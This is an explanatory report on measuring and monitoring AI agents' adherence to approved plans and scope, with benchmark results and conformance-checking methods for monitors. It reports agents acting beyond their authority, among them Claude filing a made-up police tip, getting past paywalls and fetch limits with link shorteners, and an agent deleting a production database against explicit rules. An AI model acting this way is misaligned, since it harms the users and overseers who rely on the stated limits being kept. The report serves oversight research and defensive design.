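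To measure the effect of stated scope, the researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user consented to. With Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, 0.0% of runs were overeager with the statement and 17.1% without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shares were 3.9% and 15.8%. When the researchers also varied features such as the wording of the prompt and the number of distracting files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

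Fixed rules decided which runs were overeager, and a person relabelled 50 of the runs as a check. Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The rules caught every run the person considered overeager, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. One faulty rule caused all the false alarms, so the score doesn't indicate much dispute about where the boundaries were.

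The objection matters much more to a researcher who wants to know whether an agent can infer unstated limits than to an engineer writing a plan. The engineer wants the executor to leave the finance team's files alone and has little reason to care whether it does so by judgement or by matching text. But the engineer shouldn't assume that an executor that obeys written limits will also judge unwritten ones well. It may leave the finance files alone as instructed and still delete `.env.old`, and the monitor will have no rule against that.

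### The most damaging omissions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests which omissions from an engineer's request cause the most trouble. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of operations task based on documented incidents, software vulnerabilities and tool behaviour. Each task has a fixed environment and correct action, but its request is written in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts in total. The versions vary in how clearly they express the intended action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems.

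The tests covered five combinations of agent and model, with no confirmation required. In runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or stopped, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

An unclear target was by far the worst omission. As the target's description went from an exact name to something like "the old one", the share of actions that were correct and within scope fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Making the intended action less clear reduced that share from 50.9% to 29.4%. The potential damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted or how often they acted correctly.

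Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When the user named the target, the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in at most 3% of tasks. When the user gave a range of tickets without specifying "my" files, Claude Code and Qwen Code did so in 31% of tasks and Codex in 75%. If the engineer has time to clarify only one thing in the migration plan, it should probably be the exact names of the tables and files the executor may delete.

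Naming the target is not always enough. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded the scope most often when they worked through settings that many systems share. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for other kinds of work. The migration's fifth step, switching the application to the new table, could also move invoicing if the database address is in a configuration file that the invoicing system reads. The plan should identify the setting to change and the systems that must keep their current setting.

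### Clear limits under pressure

In the clean reruns, the agents could finish their tasks within the stated scope. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 30 simulated security tests in which an agent is asked to find a secret code that it can reach only by breaking the stated limits. In one test, the agent may read helpdesk tickets visible to its account but must not change who owns a ticket. The code is in a hidden ticket that the agent can open only by reassigning it to itself. The correct response is to report that it couldn't get the code.

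Eight models made 1,440 attempts with limits in place and broke them in 558, or 39%. The share of attempts that stayed in scope ranged from 34.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.7% for Trinity Large Thinking, which found only 12.2% of the codes when it had no limits. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable at the tasks, stayed in scope 70.0% of the time. Presenting the limits as a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

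The 39% is probably somewhat too high. In 227 of the 558 cases, the agent handed in the code, which proved the violation. An AI judge identified the other 331, but an expert who checked 50 of its positive verdicts confirmed only 36. People also disagreed, even with written limits. Five experts judged whether the agent had gone outside the scope in 100 runs, and they were unanimous on only 68.

Scope statements should prevent many innocent mistakes, but they are unreliable when the executor can't finish the task without violating them. Such a task needs a monitor that can halt the executor, and the written limits at least give the monitor something to enforce. The plan can also reduce the pressure to violate those limits by making failure acceptable, for example with an instruction to stop and report if the executor can't finish a migration within them.

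User reports suggest that both missing and ignored limits occur in ordinary work. Among the Reddit reports they collected, Mittal and colleagues counted 498 (7.5%) of agents acting outside the intended scope and 863 (13.0%) of agents disobeying an explicit instruction. Fewer reports (88) described agents bypassing a security control, but survey participants rated this the most serious of the 23 kinds of failure, at an average of 4.24 out of 5. Participants most often proposed better instructions as a long-term remedy. One had started writing explicit scope boundaries and reviewing every change without relying on the agent's summary.

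### Missing and ignored limits in two real cases

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5's assignment was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and submitted a made-up witness tip through the police department's form.

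The instructions had barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they "did not rule out form submissions". The tip was marked as spam, and police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Almost anyone asked beforehand would have forbidden a false tip. But under an open default, a monitor that checked only the listed prohibitions would have had to stretch the meaning of "destructive" to stop it.

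Other cases involved restrictions that did exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. A plan is unlikely to mention every paywall an executor might meet, but one sentence could cover them all: "Treat any access restriction as a limit, and stop if the task requires getting past it."

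Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without that access, a model can't act on live sites, however it interprets its instructions.

The PocketOS database deletion involved both missing and ignored limits. Ji and colleagues present it as a scope failure, because the user meant the agent to work in the test environment but the instruction did not enforce this. Clearer instructions might not have prevented the deletion, though. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent wrote that it had guessed without checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one suggests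 that some relevant limits were already in writing.

The access token had no effective limit. It was created for managing web domains but could also delete storage volumes in the live system, according to a summary on bubbles.town. If the token had been restricted to domains, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent believed about its task. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

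A permission checker could have helped too, if it had a rule such as "change only the test environment" and could look up which environment the volume belonged to. If the command identified the volume only by a code, the checker would have had the same problem as with the job numbers. For the migration, the engineer should write down the limits, give the monitor a way to look up what each command affects, and give the executor credentials that can't reach the company's other databases.

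### Asking about the scope

An executor that notices a gap in its instructions can ask before it acts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench, whose 286 tasks were built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. Each task has an *authorization contract* that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the particular actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, an agent may consult an online forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account.

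The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The true rate could be higher, because the benchmark counts only the actions listed in each contract. Runs that completed the task had violations about as often, at 19.1%. The rate was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Longer reasoning, like stronger permission checkers, can't reliably identify a limit that nobody stated.

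Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, effort and subject area. It doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, since some tasks may both prompt more questions and give agents less reason to overstep. The simulated user also replied whenever contacted and refused every out-of-bounds proposal, which a real engineer might not do, especially in the middle of the night.

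Agents don't reliably ask questions on their own. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%, using the same agent software. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but they didn't consistently ask more often when the potential damage was greater. An engineer who wants the agent to ask before every irreversible deletion should therefore make asking a condition of the plan. In the export folder example, the executor would have to list the two files and their owners and wait for a reply. The engineer could then add a sentence naming the one file to delete, which would give the monitor a limit to enforce.

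## Comparing the execution log with the plan

A monitor can enforce a rule such as "delete only this file" by looking at one command. To find a skipped or repeated step, it has to compare the record of the work with the plan. Researchers in process mining, who study how organisations work by analysing their software records, have developed methods for this, called *conformance checking*. These methods compare a *process model*, which defines the allowed traces, with an *event log* of one or more recorded traces. Here the approved plan is the model, and each migration adds one trace to the log.

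Conformance checking finds departures and measures their size, but the engineer's rule still decides which of them are deviations. Consider two runs of the migration, and assume that each new copy of the rows overwrites the last, so that repeating it only wastes time:

- **Run A** skips the backup and copies the rows twice: create, copy, copy, check, switch, delete.
- **Run B** keeps every step and copies the rows three times: back up, create, copy, copy, copy, check, switch, delete.

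Run A is much more dangerous, but the standard scores barely separate the two.

### Token replay

Token replay represents the plan as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which steps connect places that can hold tokens. A step can run when every place leading into it holds a token. It consumes one token from each of those places and produces one in each place it leads to. For a strict sequence of six steps, the net is a line of seven places with a step between each pair of neighbours, and the work starts with one token in the first place.

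Rozinat and van der Aalst set out the method in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*. Software runs the logged steps through the net in order. If a step needs a token that isn't there, the software adds one and counts it as *missing*. Tokens left over at the end count as *remaining*. Run A gives these running totals:

| Log entry | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Reason for a missing token |
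|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Create | 2 | 1 | 1 | No backup produced the token that "create" needs |
| Copy | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Copy | 4 | 3 | 2 | The first copy used up the token |
| Check | 5 | 4 | 2 | |
| Switch | 6 | 5 | 2 | |
| Delete | 7 | 6 | 2 | |
| End | 7 | 7 | 2 | |

The last consumed token is the one in the final place, which marks the work as complete. Two tokens remain, one waiting for the backup that never ran and one from the extra copy. If *p*, *c*, *m* and *r* are the produced, consumed, missing and remaining tokens, then

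fitness = ½(1 − *m*/*c*) + ½(1 − *r*/*p*).

Run A scores ½(1 − 2/7) + ½(1 − 2/7) = 0.71. Run B also has two missing and two remaining tokens, but it produces nine and consumes nine, so it scores 0.78.

Token replay is quick, and the missing and remaining tokens show where the log departs from the plan. In an invented insurance example by Rozinat and van der Aalst, 51 of 252 high-value claims skip a required expert consultation, which produces 51 missing and 51 remaining tokens on either side of that step. The fitness for all 1,459 claims is still 0.995, so someone who looked only at the score could miss the skipped consultations.

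The method can also undercount skipped steps. Skipping three steps in a row leaves one missing and one remaining token, the same as skipping one. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen add in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* that stray tokens can make later mistakes look acceptable. Suppose an executor completes every step except the backup, then makes one after deleting the old table. The unused token at the start allows this useless backup to replay normally, and fitness rises from 0.83 to 0.86.

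### Alignments

An alignment avoids these problems by pairing the log with a complete trace that the plan allows. It consists of three kinds of move:

- A *synchronous move* matches a log entry to the same step in the plan.
- A *log move* is an entry with no matching step in the plan at that point.
- A *model move* is a planned step with no matching entry in the log at that point.

With unit costs, synchronous moves are free and the others cost 1 each. The cheapest alignment for run A costs 2:

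| Log | none | create | copy | copy | check | switch | delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | back up | create | copy | none | check | switch | delete |
| **Cost** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finding the alignment with the lowest total penalty is a shortest-path problem. For a strict sequence, the log and the plan form two sides of a grid, and a path runs from one corner to the opposite one. The path can move diagonally without penalty where the labels match, and each horizontal or vertical step adds a penalty of 1. Van der Aalst and colleagues use A*, a standard search algorithm that estimates the remaining distance so that it can ignore unpromising paths.

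They turn the cost into a score by comparing it with the worst case, in which nothing matches:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the cheapest alignment) / (cost of matching nothing).

Run A has six log entries and the plan has six steps, so the worst case is 12 and fitness is 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. Run B has eight entries and two log moves, so its fitness is 1 − 2/14 = 0.86.

*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) describes alignments as the state of the art in conformance checking. It also proves that finding an alignment is PSPACE-complete for a broad class of Petri nets, so no known method is fast in every case. A plan with a strict sequence of steps is an easy case, and checking a six-step migration takes almost no time. Checking becomes difficult for large models in which many steps can run in parallel.

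### Weighting the moves

Runs A and B have the same cost because a missing backup counts the same as an unnecessary copy. Run B's score is slightly higher, partly because its longer log raises the worst-case cost. Van der Aalst and colleagues allow each move to have its own cost, and note that skipping a payment may deserve a much higher cost than skipping a minor check.

Suppose the engineer sets the cost of skipping the backup at 10 and leaves the rest at 1:

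| | Cost | Worst case | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, unit costs | 2 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Run B, unit costs | 2 | 14 | 0.86 |
| Run A, weighted | 11 | 21 | 0.48 |
| Run B, weighted | 2 | 23 | 0.91 |

The score now reflects the danger. An engineer can also assign a partial penalty to an action that is similar to the planned one, such as copying the whole disk instead of exporting the table.

However, weights change which alignment scores lowest, as well as its score. Suppose the executor creates the table, copies the rows, and only then makes the backup. If every deviation has a weight of 1, the lowest-scoring alignment shows a backup missing from its proper place and an extra one later. With the weights above, that alignment scores 11. Another alignment scores only 4 by matching the late backup and treating the creation and copying as steps that came too early and were never repeated. The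 weight meant to expose a missing backup therefore hides the fact that the backup was late, because the lowest-scoring alignment now counts it as correct.

*History-based construction of log-process alignments for conformance checking* addresses part of this problem by deriving the costs from past executions. It says that people often set costs by judgement, which can produce alignments that don't give the most probable explanation. Past executions can show which mistakes are likely, but not how much harm they do, so it seems better to find the most plausible alignment first and then apply the engineer's weights to the departures in it. That would put the late backup back at 11.

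A test of an AI payment system shows the effect of giving every step equal weight in the score. *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) tested 18 language models in 90,000 runs of a system whose component agents hand work to one another, and compared each handoff with the expected sequence. In ten of the models, some payments skipped a return to the agent that asks the user for confirmation. An affected run contained 8 of the 10 expected handoffs and no extra ones, so it scored 88.9% even though the user had no chance to refuse the payment.

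Huang and colleagues call the skipping systematic, and every affected run took the same shortcut, but skipping was rare in some models. GPT-4.1 averaged 99.96% on payments, which implies about four or five affected runs out of 1,250. Its success rate was 100%, so measuring only results would have missed those runs. The researchers leave it to future work to weight security-critical handoffs more heavily.

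In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) express a procedure as a set of weighted rules about the trace. The score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. About 73% of the weight is on the order and number of actions. They put less on exact inputs because one early arithmetic error can make many later checks fail. They also used the score as a training reward. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) also trains with a conformance reward, based on alignments between a model's reasoning steps and a reference trace. Badly chosen weights matter more in training because they affect the model's behavior as well as its grade.

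### Checking while the work is running

An ordinary alignment needs a finished trace. If the monitor ran it after the executor's first step, it would report the other five steps as missing. Schuster and van Zelst (2020), in *Online Process Monitoring Using Incremental State-Space Expansion*, instead compute a *prefix-alignment* after each event. This accounts for every event logged so far but needs only a partial run of the plan that could still be completed properly.

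In the plan with two permitted orders, the backup can come before or after the creation. After "create", the optimal prefix-alignment has a cost of 0 because the backup can still come next. If "copy" comes next instead, the cost rises to 1. The executor has then certainly departed from the plan, but it may have done so in either of two ways. It may have skipped the backup, or it may have made a premature copy and still be about to do the backup and then the copy properly. The monitor can halt the executor without determining which happened.

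A step is missing only after the last point at which the plan allows it. Under the looser plan with five permitted orders, the executor could leave the backup until just before the deletion. The deletion is the last step, so no later step can reveal that it is missing. If the executor does nothing more after the switch, the prefix alignment will show no deviation, however long the old table remains. Elkoussy and Perez wait until the run ends to check rules that require something to happen eventually, which resemble PDDL3's "sometime" conditions. A time limit helps because it gives the run a definite end.

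Process-mining software normally receives an event after the action has happened, whereas a monitor that can halt the executor has to check each action beforehand. Elkoussy and Perez use their rules to check each action before it happens. They tested seven models on artificial procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls. When their software blocked a rule-breaking call with a warning but let the agent insist, average compliance rose for five of the models.

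Even without such checks, the agents mostly chose the right tools and inputs. Every model did worst on order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the checks on overall sequence but gave the correct answer in 94% of runs. Some of the sequence failures occurred because agents ran calls together when the procedure required them one at a time, so the 15% figure doesn't measure how many departures would have mattered in practice.

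Speed and accuracy also matter when many processes run at once. Schuster and van Zelst report that earlier online methods only approximated the cost and could overestimate it, which would cause unnecessary halts. Their method calculates the exact cost and reuses the explored part of the search when the next event arrives. *A Framework for Efficient Memory Utilization in Online Conformance Checking* (2021) describes a shortcut that checks whether the model allows the new event directly and starts a search only if it doesn't.

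### Mislabelled and missing log entries

All these methods assume that each log entry is labelled with the right step, so somebody has to decide which commands belong to which step. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) labels AI agents' actions using fixed rules that match the tool's name first, then action tags and command words. For one coding agent, it groups 175 commands into seven categories. Broad categories, like the phases of work used in some scores for coding agents, are easier to assign, but a category such as "execute" could cover both the backup and the deletion.

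One wrong label can hide a serious deviation. Backing up the table and copying its rows might use the same export command. If the monitor labels the first copy in run A as the backup, the recorded order becomes create, back up, copy, check, switch, delete. This is one of the two permitted orders, so the run gets a perfect fitness of 1 even though the company has no backup. Including the destination in the label would prevent this mistake.

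A language model can label the steps when fixed rules are too crude. In *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate smartphones, a language model matched 100 traces to diagrams of the tasks and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. If a monitor had an independent 7% chance of mislabelling each step, about a third of six-step runs would contain at least one wrong label.

Rozinat and van der Aalst remove log entries that match no step before the analysis. This is reasonable for status messages, but they warn that it may cause problems in systems where people can add new activities during a run. It would be a bad default for an AI executor, because the software would probably discard a command like the one that deleted PocketOS's storage volume. Rozinat and van der Aalst also suggest measuring *log coverage*, the share of entries that match some step. A monitor should go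 further and treat every unmatched entry that changes something as a log move.

The opposite problem is an action that was taken but never logged. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) treats an accurate and detailed log as a basic requirement, and uses the records that many organisations already keep of operations in their software. If the storage system doesn't log backups, a model move for "back up" could mean either that the executor skipped the step or that it was done but not recorded.

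Process models can mark a step as *silent*, which means it leaves no log entry, and alignments normally skip silent steps without penalty. This stops the false alarms, but the monitor will never detect a skipped backup. Token replay handles silent steps less consistently. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows that adding just one silent step to a model can change the fitness score.

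*Detection of Plan Deviation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Banerjee, Loscalzo and Thompson, 2016) presents a statistical method for detecting when a teammate has departed from a shared plan that other agents can only partly observe. For the migration, testing the backup is simpler. The log should also come from the database and storage systems, because an executor's own summary may leave out the action that matters.

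### Plans that fit everything

High fitness means little if the plan allows almost anything. If a plan lets the executor perform any of the six steps, in any order and any number of times, runs A and B both have a fitness of 1, as does a run that deletes the old table first. Researchers call such a plan a *flower model*, after the shape of its diagram.

*Precision* measures this looseness. Van der Aalst and colleagues take each event in the log, divide the number of different next steps observed at that point by the number the model allows, and average the results. They compare several models of a reimbursement-request process on a log of 1,391 cases. A good model has a fitness of 1 and a precision of 0.97, while a much looser one has the same fitness but a precision of 0.41.

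After one correct run of the migration, the strict sequence has a precision of 1 and the flower model 1/6, or about 0.17. The plan with two permitted orders scores 0.92, because the log shows only one of the two possible first steps. That plan has no fault, so an engineer shouldn't aim for a precision of 1. Precision also needs many runs to be informative, but an executor may carry out an approved plan only once. Before approving the plan, the engineer can instead count the actions it allows at each point, especially just before the deletion.

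Some versions of the precision measure ignore parts of the log that the model can't reproduce, so a model could score as precise even if it fits only a small part of the log. *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) therefore reports how much of the log each precision score covers.

Looseness is a serious problem when software learns the model from AI agents' past behaviour. Cho and colleagues ran a standard tool for this, the Inductive Miner, on public collections of agent logs. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the resulting model had a fitness of 1.00 and a precision of 0.13. For WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the figures were 1.00 and 0.10.

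Their own method records which kinds of action directly follow which. It accepted nearly all new runs by the same agents and rejected more than 99.9% of sequences made by shuffling real runs. But fitness alone was no better than chance at predicting whether an agent would fail its task. This is unsurprising, because the models came from failed runs as well as successful ones. A model learned this way can reveal unusual behaviour, but it describes what agents usually do, which may differ from what anyone approved. For example, if every earlier migration had skipped the backup, a new migration that skipped it would fit the model perfectly.

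## How closely AI agents follow their plans

A plan written before the run avoids this circularity because it sets a standard that doesn't depend on what agents usually do. Three studies have measured how closely agents follow such plans. Their definitions differ on whether an agent may add actions, skip a step for a good reason or change the plan during the run, so their figures can't be compared directly.

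### A standard plan for fixing bugs

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, in which a language model tries to fix a reported bug in a software project. Most runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and other issues from real projects. SWE-agent's instructions include a plan with four phases:

1. **Navigation**: find and read the relevant code.
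2. **Reproduction**: write a new test that triggers the bug.
3. **Patch**: edit the code.
4. **Validation**: test the edit.

The plan is only advice, and nothing stops the agent from submitting an untested patch.

The researchers labelled the actions in each run by phase. Let *P* be the set of phases in the plan, *S* the set of phases in the run, and *L* the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned order. Then

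- coverage = |P ∩ S| / |P|
- order = L / |P|
- fidelity = |P| / |P ∪ S|
- compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

The last line is the geometric mean of the other three, so a low value on one of them pulls the whole score down.

In one of the paper's example runs, the agent wrote a test for the bug before it had read the code. Navigation first appears at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. Three of the four phases are in the planned order, so order is 0.75. Coverage is 1, and fidelity is also 1 if the agent did no other kind of work. Compliance is therefore 0.75^(1/3) = 0.91, although the patch didn't fix the bug. In another run, the agent read the code, patched it and submitted the result. Each skipped phase counts twice because it lowers both coverage and order. Both are 0.5 here, so compliance is 0.63.

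The formulas count only the first appearance of each phase. An agent that tested its first patch, rewrote it and submitted the new version untested would still score 1.

### Compliance and solved issues

With the standard plan, the four models scored as follows. All are small or, by late 2026, old.

| Model | Issues solved | Compliance when solved | Compliance when unsolved | *p*-value for the difference |
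|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

These figures do not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that following the plan helps all four models. Solved runs were significantly more compliant than failed runs for only two models, and the differences were small. Issue difficulty could also explain those differences, since an easy issue may be both easier to solve and easier to work through in order. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, often skipped reproduction on easy issues and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, which probably helps explain why its failed runs look slightly more compliant than its successful ones.

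Changing the plan gives better evidence about causes. The researchers repeated the tests with no plan, with reproduction or validation removed, with extra phases for running existing tests or summarising the changes, with patching moved before reproduction, and with the standard plan repeated every five steps.

Every model solved fewer issues without the plan. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop even though it had followed the plan least closely, so a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't keep to it. Some issues were solved only without the plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers suspect that the model may have seen some of these solutions in training.

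Agents did worse overall with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini performed much worse without the validation phase, which it normally used to find and correct bad patches. Poor strategy explains only part of the harm, though. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formatted commands on 349 issues, and many of those runs ended early. It did the same on 413 issues when they just added a summary at the end.

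The reordered plan is the best test of whether an agent follows instructions. Devstral-small has the highest compliance in the table, but it also followed roughly the standard sequence when it had no plan. When told to patch the code before writing a reproduction test, it usually kept the standard order, and its order score fell from 0.99 to 0.75 in solved runs. High compliance with a familiar plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow an unfamiliar one. If a migration plan departs from common practice, the executor is likely to drift back towards that practice.

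Reminders every five steps raised the success rate of every model. Compliance rose by only 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3 and hardly changed for GPT-5 mini or Devstral-small, so higher compliance alone doesn't explain the improvement. The paper also describes DeepSeek-R1's compliance as similar, but its figures show a fall from 0.72 to 0.42 in unsolved runs. The reminders may have kept agents focused on the bug without making them follow the phases more closely. They are an easy precaution for a long migration, but they don't enforce the plan.

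Compliance averaged 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that models are less likely to have seen in training. Agents spent more of their effort reading and patching code, often without reaching validation. This comparison covers only 31 issues because the researchers kept just those that at least one model could solve with the standard plan.

Liu and colleagues don't think agents should maximise compliance. If an agent's compliance score is low and the departure looks harmful, they would remind the agent of the plan or revise it. That is sensible for bug fixing, where a bad patch can be thrown away, but a reminder won't help once the agent has deleted the old customer table.

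### Plans that agents write themselves

In plan approval, the AI system usually writes the plan itself. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents keep to plans of this kind. They used three relatively small open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model chose one of four kinds of plan:

- **Predefined**: a fixed list of steps.
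- **Sequential**: a list that the agent revises as it works.
- **Hierarchical**: a task divided into subtasks.
- **Search**: several alternative plans.

A generic executor running on the same model then received the plan in its instructions. It chose one action at a time based on what it observed, and nothing forced it to use the plan.

A rule-based checker counted the plan's structure as kept if it could match every checkable step to an action, in the declared order. It allowed extra actions in between and counted actions whether or not they worked. In one example, the plan was to take a mug from a countertop, clean it and put it in a coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, and the checker still counted the structure as kept.

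The ranges below cover the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% |

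The paper's summary gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which excludes Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The paper's text also gives a range of 65.6–69.1% for WebArena, which doesn't match the detailed results above.

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans in full, partly because the checker fails a run for one missing step and a longer plan has more steps to miss. An agent with an independent 80% chance of matching each step would match every step in 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's decline was about that steep, while Qwen's and Gemma's were much steeper. Length itself may not be the main cause, because longer plans also tended to be hierarchical and each run had a limit of 24 actions.

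The percentages are also less certain than they look. Two people judged whether the agent had kept the structure in 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, for a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35. The checker agreed with each person about as well as the two agreed with each other.

### Making the executor keep the structure

Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each kind of plan. The software, not the model, then controls how the work moves from one step to the next. They report that this raised success on ALFWorld from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek. The gain looks smaller once the comparison is broken down:

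| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Generic executor | Model's chosen kind of plan, enforced | Fixed list, enforced | Best kind of plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0% | 72.1% | 55.6% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0% | 41.5% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 47.2% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 3.8% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

The 91.8% comes from using search on every task, which the researchers could identify as the best choice only after trying all four. The search executor usually tries three or four plans, each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the most promising attempt. Extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, since three runs of a generic agent with the same judge reached only 52.6%. But a company can't use this method for actions it can't undo, such as deleting its customer table.

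Enforcing the kind of plan the model had chosen still helped on ALFWorld, but not on WebArena. The fixed list most closely resembles holding an executor to an approved sequence of steps. It did slightly better than the generic executor on three benchmarks, but ten percentage points worse on WebArena. The larger gains seem to come from dividing up the work, revising the plan or trying alternatives, rather than from following the plan alone.

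Even an enforced plan may remain unfinished when the agent runs out of actions. On ALFWorld, the fixed-list executor completed its plan in 54% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek solved about 37% of the issues but completed its plan in only 1% of tasks, so counting only completed plans as successes would have meant rejecting nearly all the working patches.

### A judge that never excuses an omission

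*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which uses language models to judge different aspects of an agent's work. One judge assesses only plan adherence. It reads the whole trace, finds the original plan and any later replacements, and gives a score from 0 to 3.

To score 3, an agent must complete every step. It may skip, reorder or modify steps only in response to an unforeseen external factor, and only with explicit reasoning. An agent scores 0 if it omits several steps or replaces them with unplanned actions without explaining why. Scores of 1 and 2 cover smaller departures.

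The judge's instructions add that omitting a required task "always counts as a failure of adherence", whatever the effect on the result. This is hard to reconcile with the top score, which seems to allow a skipped step if the agent gives a good enough reason. The conflict disappears if the agent formally replaces the plan, because the judge then compares its later actions with the new plan.

Jia and colleagues tested the judge on traces of an agent that researches difficult questions, using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to run the judge. Human annotators had recorded 65 adherence errors in 59 test runs, and the judge caught 89% of them. Only 52% of the judge's reports matched a recorded error, but the share that were correct is probably higher, because the researchers found that the annotators had missed some errors. A monitor that halted the executor on every report could still cause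 many unnecessary halts. The judge's overall scores were more reliable, matching a person's in 86% of runs when 1 and 2 counted as the same score.

### One migration, three compliance rates

The three definitions differ most on extra actions and on changes of plan:

| | Liu and colleagues | Oota and colleagues' checker | Jia and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra actions | A new kind of work lowers the score, but repeating a planned phase doesn't | Ignored | Can lower the score if unexplained |
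| Omitted step | Lowers coverage and order | Fails the whole run | Always a failure |
| Announced replanning | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | The new plan becomes the standard |

Suppose the executor makes the backup and then finds that a colleague has already created the new table. It explains this in the log and writes a revised plan that leaves out the creation step and adds a test restore of the backup. It then follows the revised plan exactly, so the full trace is "back up, copy, check, test restore, switch, delete."

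If each step counts as a phase in the formulas of Liu and colleagues, five of the six planned phases appear, all in order, so coverage and order are both 5/6. The test restore is a seventh kind of work, so fidelity is 6/7. Compliance is (5/6 × 5/6 × 6/7)^(1/3) = 0.84. The checker finds no action that matches "create the new table" and reports that the executor didn't keep the structure. The adherence judge should give full marks, because an outside event justified the change and the executor followed the new plan.

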